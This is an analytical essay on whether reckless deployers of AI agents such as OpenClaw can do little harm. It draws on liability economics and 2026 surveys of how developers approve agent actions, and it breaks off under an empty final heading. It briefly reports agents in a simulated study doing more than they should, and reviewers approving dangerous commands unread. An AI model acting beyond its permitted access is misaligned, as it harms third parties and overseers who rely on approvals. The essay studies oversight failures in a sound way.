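# Do the Most Permissive Users of AI Agents Have the Least Dangerous Access?

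## The argument that reckless users of AI agents can do little damage

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments, whereas an ordinary chatbot only returns text. Most agents today consist of a large language model and a program that carries out the actions specified in the model's output and feeds the results back to it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that such an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

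The deployer is the person or organisation that sets an agent running and decides what it may do. Some deployers review and approve each command. Others switch on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking first, and leave it running overnight. A permissive deployer is one who lets an agent take consequential actions with little prior approval, restriction or monitoring. A student who auto-approves everything inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment where the agent cannot post to the internet or touch other files) isn't permissive in this sense, because the agent can't do anything consequential there. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both human approval and sandboxing as safeguards, and warns that people who oversee an AI system often trust it more than they should. The fact that a deployer approved an action is therefore fairly weak evidence that they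 took care.

Hobbyists and small startups have a reputation for being permissive with AI agents. A common reassurance is that they have no valuable accounts, little capital and no infrastructure, so the loss is small if one of their agents goes wrong. If that is right, the people who take the most risks with agents can do the least damage with them.

### Stake and reach

The argument conflates the deployer's stake with the agent's reach. The stake is what the deployer personally loses if the agent fails, such as money, files, a job or a reputation. Reach is the total harm the agent could cause to anyone, through access the deployer gave it or access it can obtain.

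A student's agent might control a wallet with $200 of her own money and have access to nothing else. She could lose about $200, and the agent could do about that much damage. A freelance developer's agent might instead have the password to a client's customer database. He might lose the contract, but every customer in the database could be harmed. Access is dangerous if it lets an agent do a lot of damage, whoever bears the loss, so the developer's agent has dangerous access.

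Reach depends mostly on tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which draws on evidence from 177,000 agent tools, identifies five changes that widen an agent's options and amplify risk:

- from tools that perceive to tools that act
- from constrained to unconstrained environments
- from low-stakes to high-stakes uses
- from small-scale use to use across many tasks and countries
- from tools that people wrote to tools that AI wrote

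An agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot act, while one that can transfer cryptocurrency can cause immediate and irreversible losses. This comparison is based on the agent's tools and doesn't consider the deployer's wealth.

A precaution can also reduce what the owner could lose without limiting what the agent can do. When agents became a craze in early 2026, hobbyists bought so many Mac Mini computers to run them on separately that the model sold out, according to the deeplearning.ai article *Agents Unleashed*. A separate machine protects the owner's photographs and tax returns, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with an email password or an API key (a credential that lets software use a service, usually billed to the account owner) that the owner enters on it.

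### OpenClaw

The craze was for OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. Users install it on their own computer and send it instructions through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. OpenClaw passes these to an external model, often Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and carries out the actions the model selects. It can work with local files, shell commands, email, calendars and web accounts, for which it needs API keys and account credentials. Users can extend it with "skills", add-on instructions that strangers publish in online marketplaces. Pirch and colleagues report that people already entrust such agents with tasks as serious as stock trades, and that by May 2026 the project had passed 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub (stars are like bookmarks, so they measure interest,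 not use). *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, traces the software to a hobby project that had no extensive security testing before release. It calls the settings "permissive by default" because the agent inherits every privilege of the user account that installed it unless the user turns on sandboxing. Version 2.0, released on August 30, 2026, still does not turn on the sandbox automatically, so a user can become a permissive deployer without changing any settings.

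### The three premises

Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. Permissive deployers have little to lose.
2. Deployers with little to lose have little reach.
3. Deployers with large reach are careful.

So the agents that people run recklessly can do little damage.

The first premise is only about how much users have to lose, and the economics of liability offers reasons why people with little to lose might take too little care. The second connects what users have to lose with what their agents can reach, and the argument depends mostly on this premise. The last is about a different group: the banks, hospitals, software companies and AI laboratories whose agents could do serious harm. Surveys of how such organisations use agents can partly test it.

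The three premises describe tendencies, so each needs its own evidence. If every permissive deployer had little to lose, and everyone with little to lose had little reach, it would follow that nobody with large reach is permissive, which is the third premise. That inference fails when the first two premises are only true of most people. Most permissive deployers may have little to lose, and most people with little to lose may have little reach, but the exceptions to the second tendency may be the permissive people, such as those who paste a client's password into an agent because it is quicker. Even if all three tendencies are real, they don't show how much harm the exceptions do.

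### Who has made the argument

Parts of this argument are easy to find in print. Two security experts made some of them in interviews for *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune article from February 2026. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it was good that OpenClaw was happening first at the hobbyist level. Ben Seri, a co-founder of the security company Zafran, expected enterprises to be much slower to adopt such an insecure system.

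Seri's forecast is a version of the claim that those with large reach are careful. Shea-Blymyer, making a slightly different point, was glad that hobbyists tried the software before any large company did, because their experience would teach everyone "a lot about the ecosystem." This is a reason to prefer that mistakes happen early and in small settings, but it assumes only that hobbyists' mistakes do less damage than companies' mistakes, and that damage could still be large. He also told Goldman that agents become more dangerous as people give them more access. Seri advised the average user to experiment as though working in a chemistry lab with a highly explosive material, which suggests that a hobbyist's accidents could be serious.

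The argument that users with little at stake can do little damage appears most openly in *OpenClaw*, a commentary on the trade site it-daily credited to the security vendor Trend Micro. The commentary says that a personal agent that could wipe a Bitcoin wallet or destroy a digital identity is dangerous, "but that remains a personal risk", while the same software with full system access inside a company could be catastrophic. But its biggest concern is demand from enterprises, whose executives, it says, see a competitive advantage and disregard the security risks. On that account, some reckless users do have dangerous access. The commentary cites Token Security's finding that 22% of that company's enterprise customers had employees using OpenClaw without the IT department's approval. The figure covers only one vendor's customers, and it counts companies with any such employee, so it doesn't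 measure how much of their systems the agents could access.

Another example in the same article counts against the "personal risk" line. Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, left a database open, exposing 1.5 million API keys and 35,000 email addresses. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts that Moltbook's creator, Matt Schlicht, said on social media that he had not written any of the site's code and that AI had built it from his idea. The exposed keys and addresses belonged to other people, so the risk was not confined to Schlicht.

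Official guidance draws a similar line between private and corporate users. IMDA advises that personal experiments, internal company use and public-facing services carry different risk thresholds, and it recommends stronger safeguards for companies. Its examples of what individuals should keep away from OpenClaw are financial transactions and sensitive personal data, and the harms it lists are financial loss, embarrassment "or other harms". This is sensible advice for people protecting themselves, but it mostly leaves out harm to third parties.

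Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern more fully in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government. After consulting online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, they report that large organisations tightly restrict their customer-facing agents because of reputational and regulatory risks, while startups are more willing to take risks. Consumers don't need approval from a risk and compliance department, which removes a source of friction "regardless of whether the consumer has accepted the risk or simply not considered it". Reid and colleagues also agree with the principle behind the reassurance, that a deployer may reasonably accept more failures and fewer controls where the potential harm is minor.

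This supports a link between size and caution, but less firmly than it first appears. The evidence comes from conversations with selected firms in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues add that most of the agent startups they know of sell tightly scoped agents, which counts against the picture of startups as reckless. The tight limits apply to customer-facing agents, while coding and research agents in the same organisations have more freedom, on the assumption that a person or a test will check their output. Reid and colleagues do not claim that a consumer's agent has little reach.

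The most developed case that people with dangerous access tend to be careful predates OpenClaw. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety already strongly limits how fast AI is adopted for highly consequential tasks. They had compiled about 50 applications in which institutions use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as scoring criminal defendants or insurance customers. Most of these use simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from such cases that, as a general rule, a system has to perform reliably on less consequential tasks long before anyone gives it consequential decisions. They regard this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025),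 Narayanan similarly said that the consequences of errors explain much of the difference between where agents work and where they don't.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars, where they think the link between safety and commercial success is causal. Waymo deployed conservatively and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

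The mechanism is believable, but it requires a regulator who can revoke a licence, accidents that people can trace to a company, and a company that suffers when they do. Narayanan and Kapoor say that social media went differently because harms there are hard to attribute, and that market forces arguably failed. The mechanism also failed in one of their own examples. Epic, a medical software company, had a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Hospitals used it even though errors there can do serious harm. When someone runs an agent at home, no organisation checks the agent between the download and its first consequential action, so nobody is there to apply the rule about earning access.

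### What a negative correlation can and cannot do

The reassurance is at bottom a claim about a correlation, and a little arithmetic makes it precise. Let p be the chance that a deployer's agent has a permissive failure in a year, and let a be the harm if it happens. The expected harm from that deployer is p times a. Averaged over all deployers, it is

E[pa] = E[p]E[a] + Cov(p,a)

where E stands for the average across deployers and Cov for the covariance, which is negative when deployers with a high chance of failure tend to have little capacity for harm. The product E[p]E[a] is the harm to expect if recklessness and access had nothing to do with each other. Someone who offers the reassurance is betting that the covariance is negative and big enough to cancel most of that product.

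The following numbers are invented, and chosen to favour the reassurance.

| Deployers | Share of all deployers | Harm if the agent fails | Chance of failure | Contribution to expected harm per deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High access | 1% | $10 million | 3% | $3,000 |
| Low access | 99% | $1,000 | 30% | $297 |
| All | 100% | | | $3,297 |

The average chance of failure is 29.73% and the average harm is $100,990. If the two were independent, expected harm would be their product, about $30,000 per deployer. The actual figure is $3,297, so the link between access and care reduces expected harm by about 89%. People who make this argument are right that the effect could be very large.

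But 91% of the harm that remains comes from the careful, high-access group. Halving the failure chance of the low-access deployers would save about $149 per deployer. Halving it for the high-access deployers, who are already ten times as careful, would save $1,500. Incident counts would give the opposite impression. With 100,000 deployers, the low-access group would have 29,700 failures a year and the high-access group 30. Nearly every news story would be about a hobbyist, even though the high-access group would cause $300 million of damage and the low-access group about $30 million.

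If one in a thousand of the low-access deployers in fact has $10 million of reach, through somebody else's data or credentials, and is as permissive as the rest, expected harm rises from $3,297 to about $6,270 per deployer. These deployers are only 99 people out of 100,000, but they account for nearly half of that harm. The correlation between p and a hardly changes, going from −1, which it must be with only two groups, to about −0.95. A survey that found such a correlation between recklessness and access would seem to strongly support the reassurance, even though expected harm had nearly doubled.

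So knowing whether permissive deployers tend to have more or less access is little help in judging how much damage they can do. That requires estimating how many deployers are both permissive and have broad access, and how broad that access is.

The formula also treats each deployer's a as fixed, which can be wrong when many agents fail together. *How are AI agents used?* raises the possibility that one faulty update could cause correlated failures across financial systems, or that many financial agents withdrawing money at once could produce something like a bank run. A thousand small deployers using the same software and defaults may do more than a thousand times the harm of one.

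Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closest to measuring the overlap between permissive use and dangerous access. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions by agents) from customers of its public API, had its model Claude score each for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and plotted the averages for clusters of similar actions. The corner of the plot with high risk and high autonomy was "sparsely populated but not empty". About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, looked irreversible.

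These figures are mildly reassuring about the typical action but much less useful for counting dangerous deployers. The unit is the tool call, so one busy company can outweigh thousands of hobbyists, and the scores don't measure what the deployer had to lose. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were tests, which would make the corner emptier than it looks. But other choices in the method tend to understate the danger. Averaging over a cluster hides its worst members. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading, for instance, scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, whatever the size of the largest account in it. Anthropic also left out clusters with too few calls or customers, so a handful of people doing something unusual with dangerous access would not appear on the plot.

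## Why people with little to lose may take too little care

A standard economic explanation for why people with little to lose might be reckless comes from the study of accident law. Someone is judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay for the harm they could cause. A court can order them to pay $1 million, but it can't collect money they don't have. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects people's incentives to take care.

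### A $5,000 precaution

Suppose a deployer's agent has a 2% chance of causing $1 million of harm to other people, and a $5,000 precaution would cut the chance to 1%. The precaution prevents $10,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Suppose also that the deployer is strictly liable, meaning they have to pay for the harm however careful they were.

Suppose a $5,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $1 million liability by one percentage point. A deployer with $5 million would take the precaution, because it saves $10,000 in expected payments. A deployer with $100,000 can't lose more than that, so the precaution would save only $1,000 in expected payments, and the deployer wouldn't take it. The precaution only pays for deployers with more than $500,000, because 1% of $500,000 is $5,000.

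In Shavell's general version, people choose how much care to take instead of whether to buy a single precaution. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, a the harm and y the deployer's assets. The best level of care for everyone together minimises

x + p(x)a

which happens when the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. A deployer who has less than a, and who cares only about their average outcome, minimises

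x + p(x)y

instead, and stops when the last dollar of care saves the deployer one dollar. If a is $1 million and y is $100,000, that last dollar was still preventing $10 of harm to other people. Shavell shows that care rises with assets, and that people with few enough assets take no care at all.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, where deployers pay only if they took less than reasonable care. Taking the precaution then removes the whole 2% chance of having to pay, so the threshold falls to $250,000.

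| Deployer's assets | What the precaution saves the deployer under strict liability | What it saves under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000 (skips it) | $2,000 (skips it) |
| $300,000 | $3,000 (skips it) | $6,000 (takes it) |
| $600,000 | $6,000 (takes it) | $12,000 (takes it) |
| $1 million or more | $10,000 (takes it) | $20,000 (takes it) |

This advantage depends on deployers knowing what a court would accept as reasonable care. Someone who turns on auto-approve in a sandbox that still has internet access might find that hard to guess.

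Low assets also affect whether people run the agent at all. Even with the precaution, the agent costs an expected $15,000 ($5,000 for the precaution and $10,000 of remaining harm), so it should run only if the benefit is greater than that. The deployer with $100,000 skips the precaution and expects to lose $2,000, so they would run the agent for a benefit of $3,000 even though it causes $20,000 of expected harm. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses.

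These sums hold only if victims can find out who ran the agent. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish people who can't pay from people who don't get caught, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. Anonymity also weakens rich people's incentive to take care. If victims identify the deployer less than half the time, the precaution saves even a billionaire less than $5,000 under strict liability, so nobody has a selfish reason to take it.

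### Harm doesn't shrink with assets

This theory partly supports the reassurance. If people with fewer assets take less care, permissive deployers will on average have less to lose than careful ones. But Shavell gives no reason to think that poorer people can do less harm, and in his model the amount of harm doesn't depend on how much the person who causes it owns.

The theory predicts too little care only when someone could do more harm than they can pay for. Suppose the deployer with $100,000 could do at most $100,000 of damage. The $5,000 precaution would then prevent only $1,000 of expected harm, so skipping it would be the right decision for everyone. The student with the $200 wallet also can't do more harm than they can pay for, but the freelancer with the client's database password can, which makes the freelancer judgment-proof.

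This explanation of recklessness therefore gives little support to the reassurance. It explains why deployers with few assets would neglect worthwhile precautions, but it assumes they can do more harm than they can pay for.

Under this theory, rich organisations can also take too little care. A company with $200 million whose agents could do $2 billion of damage has the same ten-to-one ratio of potential harm to assets as the deployer with $100,000. It would probably spend far more on precautions than a freelancer, but the last dollar it spent would still prevent $10 of harm. Shavell points out that spoiled food or a drug with bad side effects could use up all the assets of even a large enterprise.

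Shavell also assumes that people know the odds and care only about their own losses. Many people would take some trouble to avoid hurting a stranger, regardless of how much a court could collect from them. But a hobbyist who has never considered that an agent might email the wrong person isn't weighing that risk, and having more money wouldn't necessarily change that.

### Why wealthier people aren't always more careful

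Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that when care costs money, someone who might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little, and that more wealth doesn't always lead to more care. Shavell had set this possibility aside by treating care as effort, which doesn't use up money that victims could claim.

A small example shows how Beard's result can happen. A project has a 60% chance of causing $45,000 of harm, and a $5,000 precaution would cut the chance to 50%. The precaution costs more than the $4,500 of expected harm it prevents, so a rich deployer would skip it. A deployer with only $40,000 who skips it has a 40% chance of keeping that money, which is worth $16,000 on average. With the precaution, there is a 50% chance of keeping $35,000, which is worth $17,500. So the poorer deployer takes the precaution, partly because half the time the $5,000 would have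 gone to the victims anyway.

The effect almost disappears when accidents are rare. In the original example, with accident chances of 1% and 2%, it only lowers the threshold from $500,000 to $495,000. Many precautions with AI agents are also closer to Shavell's assumption than to Beard's. Reading every command before approving it mostly takes time and patience, not money that victims could recover in court.

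*The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) argues that Beard's result fails for companies that get all their money from shareholders. Such a company would pay out spare cash as dividends rather than leave it where victims could claim it, so every dollar it spends on care is a dollar its shareholders could have kept. In the paper's model, as in Shavell's, companies that can't cover their largest possible accident take too little care. Beard could still be right about some startups that keep their investors' money in the bank to pay for growth. But I see no reason to expect many poor deployers to be too careful.

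### Giving risky work to people with less to lose

Companies can also take advantage of another firm's lack of assets. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) describes how Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and both companies illegally discharged the pesticide into the James River. The US Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the firm was worth $32 and never paid. Life Sciences had almost nothing to lose, but it could do a lot of damage because a richer company had given it the work.

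*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) tested whether liability was pushing hazardous work into small firms across the US economy. Ringleb and Wiggins measured each industry's hazard by how often its workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens. They used regressions to compare this with the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, after a sharp increase in companies' potential liability to their workers. More small firms had entered the more hazardous industries. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the incentive to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20%. They thought large companies were getting rid of their most dangerous production steps, because the diseases would appear long after the exposure and a small firm might have no assets left by then.

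The pattern might also arise without large companies handing over any work. Van 't Veld and colleagues point out that small firms that can go bankrupt after a big accident have lower costs than rivals that would have to pay for it, so they might enter hazardous industries anyway. But *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, used the same data and found more direct evidence of a transfer, since companies that faced this liability were less likely to keep the whole production process in-house. Alberini and Austin's study of toxic spills in US states from 1987 to 1995 also found signs that firms were moving riskier production into smaller firms.

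In oil shipping, by contrast, large companies took on more of the work when liability rose. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 exposed shippers to much greater liability, and many people predicted that big oil companies would leave the work to small operators with bad ships. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, found that about 20 major oil companies instead increased their share of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States from 28.8% in 1989 to 62.2% in 1990, and that their share stayed above 60% until his data ended in 1996. Companies with only one ship did increase their share of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States, from 29.6% in 1980 to 45.5% in 1991, according to figures cited by Van ’t Veld and colleagues. But those figures count ships instead of cargo, and most of the period came before the law, so Brooks's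 data are better evidence of how the oil companies responded.

Brooks thinks the oil companies kept the work because courts might make them pay for a contractor's spill. In his example, a company has a job that could cause 1,000 units of damage, and it could hire a contractor with assets of 500. If the company never has to cover the damage the contractor can't pay for, hiring the contractor raises their joint expected profit from 79 to 86, and the contractor takes little care. Hiring stops being worthwhile once the company has a 70% chance of having to cover that damage. If the possible damage doubles, this threshold falls to about 57%.

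When companies don't have to pay for their contractors' accidents, they have a reason to give dangerous work to people with few assets. This weakens the claim that deployers with little to lose also have little dangerous access. It isn't clear how often companies do this on purpose. Schwarcz's *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* recounts a dispute in which the law professor Lynn LoPucki argued that such arrangements were eroding corporate liability, while James White replied that the data showed no increase in their use. With AI agents, though, a company can give a freelancer dangerous access just by sending him a password, even if it has no plan to evade liability.

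### Other reasons for large organisations to be careful

Large organisations have reasons to take care besides the risk of paying damages. They can employ security staff and spread the cost of a precaution over many agents. If a company runs 100 agents in a sandbox that cost $5,000 to set up, it pays $50 per agent, while a hobbyist with one agent pays the full $5,000. Auditors and insurers can demand evidence of controls, and a regulator can act against a company long before it runs out of money. Brooks notes that US firms that repeatedly broke safety or environmental rules faced more oversight and larger fines, and that companies' share prices fell when the Environmental Protection Agency named them as major polluters.

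*Hazard Abatement as a Function of Firm Size*, a RAND study based on a survey of 2,000 members of a US small-business federation, found that larger firms and firms in riskier industries were more likely to act on workplace hazards. Shavell's theory would predict this pattern, but it would also appear if precautions cost larger firms less, so the survey can't show how much the firms' assets mattered.

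Competition can discourage care. Van ’t Veld and colleagues show that if neither production nor safety gets cheaper with size, liability lets the smallest firms drive out the rest, because bankruptcy protects them from the full cost of large accidents. Large firms have the advantage if doubling a firm's size at least halves its accident rate per unit of output. AI agents probably fall between these cases. One sandbox design can serve thousands of agents, but reading each agent's commands takes a person's time, and a company in a hurry can save money by skipping it.

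Employees don't bear most of their company's losses either. Even if the employer has billions, an employee who stands to lose a job worth $100,000 has as little selfish reason to take the $5,000 precaution as the deployer with $100,000. A lot therefore depends on whether the employer pays for precautions and checks that people use them.

### Insurance and other remedies

Judgment-proof people have little reason to buy liability insurance. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. One remedy Shavell considers is compulsory insurance, which most US states already required of car owners.

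In the earlier example, an insurer that could observe the precaution and charged only the expected loss would charge $10,000 with the precaution and $20,000 without it. The deployer with $100,000 would now spend $5,000 on the precaution to save $10,000 on the premium. They would also run the agent only if it was worth more than $15,000 to them, which is the right test because that amount covers both the precaution and the expected loss.

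If the insurer can't observe how careful a deployer is, compulsory insurance can reduce care. The premium is the same however careful the deployer is, and a fully insured deployer no longer risks even their own $100,000, so they have no financial reason to take any care. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently out of a similar fear. Shavell expects insurers to find it easier to check safety devices than behaviour. For AI agents, an insurer could probably check that a sandbox was on, but would find it much harder to tell whether someone reads the commands they approve.

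Insurance requirements can also shut out people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile, as Shavell discusses in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005). A student can't pay a five-figure premium to try out an agent. She shouldn't have to if the agent can only reach her own $200, but an insurer would need to verify that limit, and she could give the agent more access in a minute by pasting in a new password. Enforcement would also be difficult, since drivers have to register their cars but anyone can download OpenClaw.

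Requiring deployers to have minimum assets would be cruder. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses but has an expected loss of only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would exclude people who could easily pay the expected loss and might have run the plant fairly safely.

Making a richer party pay seems more promising when one is involved. Shavell thinks this reduces risk to the extent that the richer party has assets and can control what the injurer does. A client who gives a freelancer a database password often has both assets and control, since the client can limit the password to the records the job requires, but a volunteer who publishes agent software for free may have neither. Brooks also mentions that a small contractor may take less care if it expects victims to sue the richer company instead.

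Safety regulation and criminal law don't depend on what the deployer owns. A regulator could require everyone to take the $5,000 precaution if it knew which precautions worked and could find the deployers. But deployers who complied would still ignore most of the remaining $10,000 of expected harm when deciding whether to run the agent. The threat of prison can deter people with no money, although Shavell notes that criminal sanctions are costly for society.

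Victims of a judgment-proof deployer would still need compensation. Shavell suggests that governments could require potential victims to insure themselves, or could set up a public fund like those in New York and New Jersey for people hurt in road accidents. Either would help compensate victims without giving deployers more reason to be careful.

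## Whether people with more at stake give agents less freedom

Shavell's theory predicts that people with more to lose will take more care. If so, they should approve fewer of an AI agent's actions without looking and set tighter limits on what it can do. Several studies from 2026 measured how much freedom people give their agents, mostly among software developers, who took up agents early. None measured how much those people could lose, so the studies test the prediction through rough substitutes, such as whether someone works on a safety-critical system, or whether they are at work or at home.

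### Developers of safety-critical systems

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65 worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. The researchers asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action without close review, including reading secrets, running destructive commands and changing production systems. For six of the seven types, developers working on the safety-critical systems did this more often than the other developers.

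If people with dangerous access were more careful, the difference should have gone the other way. But the survey doesn't show that these developers' agents had dangerous access. Someone who works on hospital software might use an agent only to write test scripts, and the hospital might test every change again before using it. Wu and colleagues also point out that approving an action without much thought is reasonable when the action is familiar and harmless.

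The question about approvals could also make some permissive people look careful. A developer who has told an agent never to ask for permission sees no requests, so they can't approve one without reading it. The survey asked whether people restricted their agents' access, but it didn't ask about allowlists, lists of actions an agent may take without asking. If developers of safety-critical systems use allowlists less, they would see more requests and have more chances to approve one carelessly.

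Developers who knew about the dangers also tended to approve actions less carefully. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might hear about more incidents and also get tired of approving actions, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The odds of often approving without close review were still 2.76 times as high for those who knew of incidents or worrying practices. Wu and colleagues report no such adjustment for the safety-critical group, so heavier use might explain some of that group's difference.

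### How far to trust the survey

Wu and colleagues recruited volunteers in August and September 2026 through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take surveys. They offered $6 for a valid response, which attracted many invalid ones. They received 583 submissions and threw out 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, failed an attention check or had another obvious problem. In five of the submissions, the respondent claimed to be a bot or language model.

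The next step removed 251 responses, far more than the previous one. The remaining social media responses fell into a fast group and a slow group, so Wu and colleagues excluded anyone who had finished in under 13 minutes, the point at which a response was equally likely to belong to either group. They then checked suspicious cases by hand and removed seven more, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

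This screening was probably worth doing, but it may have excluded some honest people who answer quickly, and it can't have caught every fake. The time limit didn't exclude any Prolific respondents, and the main results were in the same direction for the Prolific and social media groups, which is reassuring. The results on risk awareness were less certain in the social media group alone, and some of those estimates were compatible with no effect.

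The sample isn't random, so we can't infer from the percentages how common these habits are among developers in general. The answers are also self-reports covering the past month. Someone who tends to tick a lot of boxes might tick "safety-critical" and also say "often" to every question about approvals. Wu and colleagues looked for signs of this and found some evidence against it, but they treat all their associations as exploratory.

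### Does the freedom depend on the person or the job?

Wu and colleagues also asked people to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning, on a scale from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). They split each rating into four parts:

rating = overall average + developer effect + activity effect + remainder

The developer effect is how much more or less freedom a developer gives agents across all activities, and the activity effect is how much more or less freedom all developers give agents for an activity. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. The standard deviation of the developer effects was about 3.6 times that of the activity effects.

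The remaining 70.3% of the variance includes any tendency to be stricter about whatever is risky in one's own job, so these results don't show that people hardly consider risk when they decide how much freedom to give. One developer might supervise testing closely because her tests use live patient records, while another might supervise deployment closely because his changes go straight to customers. Both would be responding to risk, but their choices would mostly cancel out in the average for each activity. Each person rated each activity only once, so the model can't separate this tendency from noise.

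Developers also didn't clearly give agents less freedom in more dangerous activities. They gave agents the least freedom in planning, where 34% chose a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 53% for testing. A bad plan isn't obviously more dangerous than a security mistake, so developers may have wanted to control the direction of the work. Their reasons for interrupting agents fit this explanation, since 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command, although misunderstandings are presumably more common.

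A developer who gives agents a lot of freedom could compensate by adding safeguards, such as restricted access or a log of everything the agent does. Wu and colleagues tested 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard and found no significant association between freedom and safeguards in any of them. However, more freedom was associated with more approvals without close review in 48 of 77 pairings.

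### What people say about risk

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, got a very different picture by asking people how they decide. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Most of these people said that risk affected their decisions:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow actions in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
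| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Less likely to allow an agent to delete files | 69.2% |
| Would never give an agent access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| More careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |

The last row comes closest to comparing the same people with different amounts at stake. It somewhat supports the idea that people are more careful when their employer or its customers could suffer. The other 69.2% may also treat work and home differently but not have picked that option from the list. It is also unclear whether the extra care comes from fear of losing a job, concern for other people or an employer's rules.

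The survey didn't ask about the size of people's employers, so Salerno and colleagues can't say whether respondents at large companies were more careful. Of the 18 people they interviewed, 13 worked at companies with more than 500 employees. One of them described a deadline three hours away and said, "I'm not going to read anything". Another sometimes just crossed their fingers. The only interviewee from a startup described reading requests and approving them by hand, and found it exhausting. Interviews with 18 volunteers can't show that startups are more careful than large companies, but they do show that some people at large companies don't check what their agents are doing.

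Salerno and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and online communities, so their sample isn't random either. They built the survey from what people had said in the interviews, which makes it good for finding out whether others recognise the same considerations. But a respondent who sees "risk" among the options may give it more weight than they would on a busy day.

### How both can be right

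The two surveys mostly compare different things. Salerno and colleagues asked people whether they are more careful with risky actions than with safe ones. The comparison of safety-critical developers with everyone else is between different people. Someone can be more careful with risky actions and still be less careful than another person about everything, as in this invented example:

| Developer | Web access approved without close review | File deletion approved without close review |
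|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 30% | 10% |
| Hospital software developer | 50% | 20% |

Both developers could truthfully say that they decide based on risk, but the hospital developer approves twice as many deletions without checking. The survey by Wu and colleagues partly fits this pattern. Only 21% of developers often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let them access the internet and other connected services that way. Developers were somewhat more careful about the more sensitive action, but those working on more dangerous systems were no more careful than the rest.

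People may also be less careful than they think. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, but 33.6% admitted they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The agents sometimes did more than they should have, and in most of those cases a person had explicitly approved the action.

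Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

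Those testers were working on someone else's practice project, so they had almost nothing to lose. People might be much more careful when a command could delete their own company's database. The experiment shows how little protection an approval can provide, but not whether having more at stake makes people more careful. Anthropic also used the results to justify removing most of these approval requests.

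The company's usage data are weaker evidence than they seem. Users approve 97% of requests in Claude Code, but most requests are probably safe, so a careful person would approve most of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do in a way that people can understand, while a single command may not mean much to them.

### What people's settings show

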